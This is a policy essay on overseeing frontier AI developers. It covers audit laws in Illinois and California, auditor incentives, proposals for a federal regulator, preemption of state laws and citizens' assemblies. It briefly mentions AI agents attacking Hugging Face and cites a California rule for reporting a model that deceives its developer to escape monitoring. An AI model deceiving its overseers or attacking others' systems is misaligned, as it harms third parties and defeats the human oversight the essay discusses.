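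Companies will object that this much access puts their secrets at risk. An auditor could address this by letting only a few of its staff read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for this arrangement, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

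Audits can also go out of date, because a company may change its model, or the software around it, a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

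### Three state laws

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that the requirement remained contentious among some industry groups.

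California concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a state designation for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must be on the registry.

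| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may, at market rates | The developer may, if the fee is reasonable | The developer |
| Who sees the report? | No rule for clients' reports; verifiers report yearly to the state on their own methods and funding | The developer | The developer sees all of it; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
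| What follows a bad result? | No penalty | No penalty | A fine, if the developer broke the Act or its own safety framework |
| What follows careless auditing? | The verifier can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration | No penalty for the auditor |

The Illinois audit applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can forbid it to take notes or copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and the redacted report within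 30 days.

However, the auditor checks whether the company complies with a framework the company itself wrote. The Act lists ten matters the framework must address, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A company could get a clean report by promising little and keeping its promises. If it breaks them, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a bad report doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw a model.

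California considered giving developers a strong reason to hire verifiers voluntarily. Under an early draft of SB 813, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The enacted law drops both provisions and makes an audit under a standard identified by the state relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit. Dropping the protection was probably wise, since developers would have been paying for certificates that protected them from lawsuits by people they harmed, but it leaves them with much less reason to hire a verifier.

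The enacted version of AB 1405 is also weaker in one respect than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The enacted text bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The rule is stricter for people moving from a client to an audit firm. The firm can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous twelve months, had an important role at the client in the work being audited. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and California's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

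Hadfield and Clark's model requires checkers to be licensed and companies to hire one. California now has something close to the licensing requirement, and Illinois has the hiring requirement. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no state body approves them in advance. California's registration rule appears to cover only audits under Californian law, so the two states' laws don't form a single system. A federal law could impose both requirements, and the Illinois Act already lets developers comply through federal rules if those require equivalent audits. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because its provisions on auditors are voluntary.

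### When a lax audit pays

Under all three laws, the company being audited will normally choose its auditor. This can give the auditor a financial reason to keep quiet about problems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an audit firm earns $4 million a year from an AI developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and finds a serious problem. If it reports the problem, the developer will hire someone else and the firm will lose $20 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out and the state will revoke its licence, which would cost it $100 million in all. Its expected loss from keeping quiet is therefore $10 million, half of what it would lose by reporting.

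If the firm keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing $100 million, an expected cost of $10 million. That is less than the $20 million it would lose by reporting, so a firm that cared only about money would keep quiet unless the chance of exposure rose above 20%.

The table shows what happens if the rules change but the chance of exposure and the value of the licence stay the same.

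| Arrangement | Fees lost by reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $20 million | $10 million | Keeping quiet, by $10 million |
| Rotation: the developer must change auditors after one more year | $4 million | $10 million | Reporting, by $6 million |
| Random assignment: the state draws an auditor from a list each year | $0 | $10 million | Reporting, by $10 million |
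| The state pays, but the developer still chooses | $20 million | $10 million | Keeping quiet, by $10 million |
| The state chooses and pays | $0 | $10 million | Reporting, by $10 million |

Rotating auditors reduces the future business a firm could lose by reporting honestly. But each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch and may miss things its predecessor would have caught. Rotation also doesn't protect the firm's business with other developers, who may avoid an auditor known for being strict.

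Random assignment would keep auditors from going easy on developers to win fees or a reputation for leniency, because a developer couldn't reward a lenient firm with more audits or avoid a strict one, even if it still paid for the audit. It could still offer the firm consulting work or hire its staff, so the state would also need rules against both.

If the government pays the auditor but the developer can still replace it, the auditor still has $20 million to lose. Government payment therefore makes no difference unless the state also chooses the auditor. The auditor then depends on officials, who may have their own reasons for wanting a particular result.

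SB 813 and SB 315 both forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, such as a bonus for a clean report. But both laws allow ordinary repeat business, like the $20 million in the example. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, as well as urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It could set standards, subject to government approval, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the example, if such a body rechecked a quarter of all audits and always recognised a lax one, the expected cost of keeping quiet would rise to $25 million. Reporting would then leave the auditor $5 million better off than keeping quiet, even if the developer still chose and paid the auditor.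 Companies might accept this more readily than random assignment, but the body would need access to the same confidential material as the auditors it checks.

Auditors care about more than money, and some took up the work because they were worried about AI. But a state that makes audits compulsory can't count on every firm that enters the market to share their motives.

### Too few auditors and no settled standards

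The most practical objection, which echoes the doubts of Narayanan and colleagues, is that there may be too few qualified auditors. The people who know most about frontier models tend to come from the developers, and a rule like California's bars some of them for a year from the audits they understand best. The work is also expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. An investigator that can't afford its tools without help from the company it is investigating is not fully independent, even if its staff are honest.

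A shortage of auditors also weakens the threat of losing a licence. If the law required an audit every year and only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a state would hesitate to close one of them down. The firms would know this, and the 10% chance of losing the licence in the example would shrink.

Auditors also have few generally accepted standards for the safety of frontier models. Illinois nonetheless tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", while AB 1405 requires widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Brundage and colleagues concede that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their confidential information.

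An earlier draft of SB 813 would have put a new state commission in charge of this. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. The enacted law instead requires an existing agency to develop, by January 2028, criteria for choosing verifiers, with help from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The first Illinois audits can begin that month, so their auditors may have little guidance.

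Supporters reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. Frontier auditing could start with what assessors can do now and become more demanding as methods improve. Firms that lack some of the necessary skills could work together or subcontract parts of the job. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors in tiers and protecting good-faith auditors from some legal risks. To create demand, they propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy and clarify which AI risks insurers cover.

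A legal deadline in 2028 helps with the shortage of auditors, because few firms will train them for a market that doesn't exist and the deadline gives firms a reason to start. It does less to ensure good standards, since demand for audits can also attract firms that sell a quick, cheap checklist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want independent analysts to publish assessments of the auditors' quality. An early audit could still catch a company that had skipped a test it promised to run, because that depends more on access to records than on a mature science of AI safety. Judging whether the test was any good is much harder, and for now an auditor should probably state in its report that it can't do so.

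## Public representation through legislatures and civilian regulators

An auditor can check whether an AI company kept its safety promises, but somebody still has to decide whether the promises were good enough. Many people think elected government should decide, with a legislature setting the rules and a civilian agency enforcing them.

The strongest argument for oversight by legislatures and civilian regulators is that the public already has representatives who decide how much risk people should bear from aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Voters can remove legislators who decide badly, but nobody outside a company can vote out its board. The legislature can question a regulator's officials, cut its budget or change its powers, and a company can challenge its orders in court.

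These limits protect companies too. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan says the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A company facing a published standard at least knows what it has to do, and a judge can ask whether officials followed it.

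A law can also ease the competitive pressure that discourages careful companies from slowing down, because a legal duty to test applies to their rivals too. Senior employees acknowledged that pressure in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter suggests that some people inside the companies want government to do what their employers can't do alone. But its signers aren't a random sample, so it is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

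The case is weak where it relies on elections, which are a blunt way to find out what people want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A voter angry about a data centre next door and a voter worried about bioweapons would have given the same answer, and Congress would have learned nothing from either about testing models before release. This is one reason some people prefer to put such questions to a citizens' assembly.

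### What the public can already see

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the two laws are very similar. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, make large developers publish a safety framework, and require a public report with each new frontier model. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

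| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of what each model was trained on |
| What goes to officials | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; filings on who owns the company | Reports of serious incidents; technical documents on request; the results of the Commission's own tests |
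| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Californians can read a company's safety plans, but its incident reports go to state officials. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public may learn of the incident only as part of an anonymised yearly total. Confidentiality keeps useful details from attackers and probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents a hospital choosing between two models from finding out which one had the incident.

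Neither state makes a company ask permission before it releases a model. The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, and if these don't show whether a company is complying, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise serious concerns about large-scale harm, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, which it could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

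Voters don't elect the Commission's members, but they do elect the European Parliament, which can dismiss them. The public gets much less information than the Commission does, because most of what a company hands over stays confidential. The summary of training material is more useful to authors with copyright concerns than to people trying to assess catastrophic risks. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

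### Three proposals for a federal regulator

The United States has no comparable federal law. Three proposals from the summer of 2026 would change that, and each gives a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. OpenAI published its "blueprint for a federal framework" on 2 June, and ARI's plan followed in August.

The third came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the successor, both from Trahan's office, show how much the bill changed.

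| Right | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's plan | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | Public frameworks and test findings; reports of incidents with deployed models | Public frameworks; confidential quarterly filings on automated AI research | Public frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Public frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
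| To inspect | CAISI tests the most capable models before release; private assessors make periodic checks | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, for the very largest developers |
| To stop | None | An emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | No emergency power, though courts could order a company to comply | Commerce can suspend a model for 45 days, then for 90 days at a time |
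| To punish | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts given | Penalties set by statute | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

OpenAI's plan would let the government inspect a model but not block its release. Suppose CAISI recommended a stronger filter after finding that a new model gave real help with a biological weapon. The developer could release the model unchanged, as long as it published the finding and explained its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result.

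Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the blueprint's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also weakens the test when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems a sensible compromise, since OpenAI reasonably fears that an agency with no deadline could block a product by being slow.

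OpenAI also proposes limiting incident reports to deployed models. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the proposal would have required OpenAI to report the attack.

ARI pays much more attention to what companies do internally. Every three months, a developer would tell the government how far it had automated its AI research. The report would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI systems' output that a person examined. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have four business days to disclose it. ARI took this design from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and promptly disclose major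 events in between.

Most of this information would stay with officials. The public would get a summary of the part on safety, evaluation and human oversight, plus an annual report combining all developers' figures. No developer could be punished for a truthful disclosure alone. This matters because a company that expected a penalty for a bad number would have a reason to measure something else.

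Under ARI's plan, government employees would examine developers from the start, as bank supervisors examine banks. Private verifiers could help later, but only the government could judge whether a company's framework was adequate. This would fill the gap in Illinois's audit law, which leaves that judgment to the company. ARI would also bar the regulator from lowering safety margins from one round of standards to the next.

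The draft Great American AI Act relied more on private verifiers and gave them immunity from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. ARI opposes such immunity once the government depends on the verifiers' work. ARI is probably right, because immunity makes it even less risky for a verifier to keep quiet about a problem.

The FRONTIER Act added an emergency power that the draft lacked. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No other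 federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, but the security agencies might find different grounds, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let a developer redact trade secrets or security details from what it published, as long as it justified the redactions publicly and sent officials the complete version. Khan recommends the same arrangement for OpenAI's blueprint, which lets the developer decide what to withhold. Under the act, incident reports would remain confidential, and Congress would get an anonymised summary each year.

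### What the midterm elections change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will control the committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, so they can get information from an AI company without passing a law or asking the president. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and Democrats and outside groups have said they want to examine how the companies disclose safety incidents.

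Subpoenas are still a poor substitute for regular reports, because a committee has to know what to ask for and usually asks after something has gone wrong. Democrats also haven't settled who will handle oversight. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts to work out quickly what caused an AI incident. The caucus is informal, though, and can't compel anyone to talk to it.

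The elections will have less effect on legislation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will therefore need Republican support for almost all AI laws and Trump's signature for most of them.

Obernolte hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress convened, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. Her version would reportedly add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. These additions would bring the act closer to ARI's plan, but losing its Republican co-author would make it harder to pass.

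### Are legislatures too slow?

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and Khan points out that four years later the incidents they must report still had no settled definition. Developers can release several generations of models in that time. AI legislation may face the same delay, because terms such as "severe risk" and "loss of control" are at least as hard to define.

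Supporters of regulation reply that a legislature doesn't have to keep up with every model, because it can set the goal and let an agency fill in the details. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require it to review them every year. Emergency orders could be much faster. Legislators also respond to events. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

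This reply is convincing about the daily work of regulation, but less so about getting the first law passed. Khan warns that an agency with the freedom to keep revising its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the most. American law limits this influence by making agencies consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. That takes months, but the delay makes it harder for companies to rewrite the rules in private.

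Legislating quickly can also produce bad law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-sponsored a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

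### Can a regulator find the experts?

CAISI had a budget of $15 million a year when the draft Great American AI Act appeared. The draft would have raised this to $100 million and allowed salaries above the normal federal scale, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If each expert cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, $100 million would employ 200 experts and leave nothing for computers or secure buildings. Congress would also have to vote separately to provide the money, because the draft only authorised it.

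Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for government to examine directly. With so few developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than private assessors, which make more sense where there are thousands of products to check. ARI reaches a similar conclusion and would bring in private verifiers mainly if the volume of work grew too large.

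Like auditors, many of these experts will have to come from the companies, and some will want to go back. Khan therefore recommends rules that keep officials away from decisions about former employers and make them wait before joining a company they regulated. OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary government jobs for industry researchers but doesn't include such safeguards.

Even a well-staffed agency would depend on the companies for part of its science. There is no agreed way to measure how close AI systems are to improving themselves without human help. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the developers, using measurements they supply. Khan objects that whoever defines this measure also decides what counts as dangerous. The agency could accept the companies' data and advice, but it should publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself.

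### Could federal law remove state protections?

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. AI companies want this because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a conference in December 2026 that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. That is a fair complaint about state technology laws in general, but it has little force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because few small businesses can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

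CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA expects. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

Congress has so far resisted blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The draft Great American AI Act then proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, the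 Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

The lawmakers had good reason to worry, because the draft gave companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York will require a report within 72 hours. If the federal deadline had replaced New York's, officials there could have learned of incidents twelve days later. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, so on this point it would match New York and improve on California.

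There could also be a period with no working rules. The FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework, and private verifiers might start later still. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing laws, namely SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. If it removed them immediately, companies could drop duties they were already carrying out. OpenAI says pre-emption should come only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress will override state laws first, because that is much quicker than building an agency.

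Congress could avoid this by making the federal rules a floor. Under ARI's plan, obeying a federal rule would satisfy a state one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Trahan moved towards this in an outline she released on 19 November, which would preserve stronger state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lieu also says he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

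A federal floor would not give companies the single rulebook they want, since any state could go further. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which law is stronger when one has faster reporting and the other has tougher audits. But a floor would let a state respond to a danger that Congress had missed. If Congress insists on replacing state laws, it could keep each state duty in force until the corresponding federal one is working. Companies would have some duplicate paperwork for a year or two, but firms that spend billions on AI can easily afford it.

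## Public representation through citizens' assemblies, trusts and board seats

Even a good federal law would give most of the people affected by frontier AI no say in how it is overseen. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a model trained in San Francisco, but she can't vote for Congress, and CAISI doesn't answer to her. An office worker in Ohio can vote, but he has to use the same vote for taxes, immigration and every other issue.

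Elections also work best when voters can correct mistakes. If a government sets a bad tax rate, voters can replace the government and the next one can change the rate. But no government can recall a model's weights after a company has published them. People who would bear an irreversible risk such as this have good reason to want a say before anyone takes it.

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ordinary people should help decide what AI is for and what it should never do. She makes this argument against experts as well as companies. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI, but it mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

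Some proposals would choose these people by lot. Others would rely on trustees, a charity or employees' representatives with power inside the company.

### How an assembly works

A citizens' assembly resembles a jury that makes policy recommendations. The AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, ran one in November 2025 and describes it in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). It had six steps:

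1. Invitation. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random from French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex.
2. Volunteering. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 said they could attend for four days.
3. Stratified selection. The organisers drew 40 of the volunteers by a weighted lottery, which adjusted each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political leaning.
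4. Evidence. The members heard from AI specialists and two members of parliament, and could question them.
5. Deliberation. Small groups identified eight clusters of issues, and the assembly reduced them to five.
6. Decision. The members debated draft proposals together, voted where they had to choose, and edited the final wording on a large screen.

The assembly produced 20 proposals, which bind nobody. The organisers call them a basis for further discussion.

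Other assemblies have had more effect. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite Ireland, where assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums. The assemblies made recommendations, and the voters turned them into constitutional law. The recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate were not binding, although One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* describes them that way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals on unfiltered, but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly's decision binds a government or company only if a law or contract makes it binding.

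### Can 40 people represent a country?

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and organisers choose a 40-person panel by simple random selection. Each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone outside the group, so the chance that the group gets no seats is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. A larger panel makes this much less likely, though very small groups can still miss out.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no seats on a panel of 40 | Chance of no seats on a panel of 100 |
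|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% |

One member may not be enough either, since that person can be shy or unlike the rest of the group. The 5% group has about a 40% chance of getting one seat or none on the panel of 40. Stratification can solve this by reserving two seats for the group, but only if the organisers thought of the group beforehand and know who belongs to it.

Stratification also can't bring in people who refuse to come. Only 2.5% of the Swiss addresses produced a volunteer. Among those who answered the political question, people who placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) made up 11.2% of survey respondents but only 6.8% of volunteers. The weighted lottery raised their share to 8.1% in the final group. The organisers don't list opinions about AI among the traits they balanced, so people unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it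 could have been overrepresented.

A small panel also measures public opinion poorly. If a country were split exactly in half on a question, a random panel of 40 would divide at least 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. This is one reason to require broad agreement, as DemNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends. A vote of 32 to 8 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such panels. The panel's reasons probably matter more than its vote count, because its members have heard evidence and argued about it, which most voters haven't.

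### What the trials found

The Swiss assembly asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. These are recognisable policies, and they are decent evidence that 40 strangers can agree on something useful in four days. However, none of the proposals covered when a company should stop training a frontier model or hold back its release, so the trial provides little evidence of how an assembly would handle the decisions that make frontier AI hard to oversee.

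An earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, used public input to train a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans for a model's "constitution", a document setting out the values and rules that its developer trains it to follow. They trained a model on those principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas.

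The trial shows that a developer can turn public input into training material without obviously making the model worse. It doesn't show that the public wrote better rules overall, since a model can be less biased and still be bad at refusing dangerous requests. The trial also didn't give the public a lasting role. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with help from outside experts and the model itself.

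Other companies have run larger consultations. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of getting public input. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz sees such efforts as useful building blocks, but objects that the companies set the agenda, that they don't have to follow the results, and that some of them screen out people who know little about AI. Such screening is odd in a consultation meant to represent the public, since people who never use AI can still lose their jobs to it.

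### Why a survey gives nobody a right

Surveys reach far more people than assemblies do. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, for which the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov recruited them from its online panel, and the results are weighted to match the population. Among other things, YouGov asked them whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

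| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

AI companies came last, which counts against self-governance. But the federal government was only five points ahead, even though 71% of respondents wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. People can want rules and still distrust the officials who would write them. Independent experts did much better, but the result doesn't show who should appoint them or what power they should have.

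Low trust in government may be partly specific to the United States. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 42% trusted Swiss public authorities to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies. The survey's wording was different, though, and only about a tenth of the people invited replied.

None of this gives the respondents any power. Anthropic paid for the survey and decides what to do with the answers. If 90% had told it to stop training new models, it would have had no duty to stop or to explain why it was carrying on. A respondent can't demand evidence, question an executive or complain when the company does the opposite of what most people wanted. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) goes further by asking the public for difficult questions and promising to report what the company does about them. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes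 these reports, but they can't make it do so.

### How much power each design would have

An assembly could have power if a government attached consequences to its decisions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would use federal contracts to give its decisions consequences. One Project, a nonprofit that promotes economic democracy, wants a Global AI Assembly with much wider authority. The table compares these two proposals with employee seats on company boards and with three bodies that companies have already set up.

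| Design | Who sits on it | What it could do | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's AI Constitution Council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Choose the constitutions that qualify a model for federal contracts | Companies can give up the contracts |
| Global AI Assembly | People chosen by lot, supported by technical staff | Set limits on AI and hold shares in AI companies | Governments would have to enforce most of the limits |
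| Employee seats on boards | Representatives of a company's staff | See board papers and vote | Shareholders can keep the deciding vote |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees, who elect their successors | Elect and remove most directors | Large enough shareholder majorities can change its powers |
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 directors, nine of them also on the company's board | Control the company's board | Its directors are mostly overseeing themselves |
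| Meta's Oversight Board | Lawyers, former officials and other experts | Overrule Meta on individual posts | Meta can reject its policy advice and decides on its future funding |

Frazier's Council members would serve two-year terms, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research groups and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. CAISI would analyse the submissions and could call the Council back if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate. Developers would not have to adopt one, but Frazier expects few to give up government business by refusing, and thinks other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

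The plan is fairly practical because it only requires a condition on what the government buys, not the power to stop a model. But a developer that gets 2% of its revenue from federal contracts might give them up. It could also train one version for the government and another for everyone else, which Frazier's plan allows. And a constitution sets out what a model should do but doesn't ensure that the model does it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI presumably didn't want them to.

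One Project proposes that citizens decide which risks are unacceptable and technical staff turn those decisions into standards. It also wants the public to own a governing share of large AI companies, so that public representatives could influence them from inside. Existing governments would do most of the enforcement through controls on advanced chips, laws such as the EU's AI Act, taxes and lawsuits. One Project thinks public ownership is most likely to happen in a crisis, when AI companies need a bailout and governments can demand shares in return. Its ownership proposal is therefore more a plan for a future emergency than a way to oversee the companies now.

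### People in other countries

The worker in Manila would have no place on Frazier's Council, which is only for Americans. A global assembly could include her, but the Philippines has about 1.4% of the world's population, so a simple worldwide lottery for 100 seats would leave it out about 24% of the time. A country of 10 million people would be left out almost 90% of the time. The organisers could balance regions but couldn't give every country one of the 100 seats.

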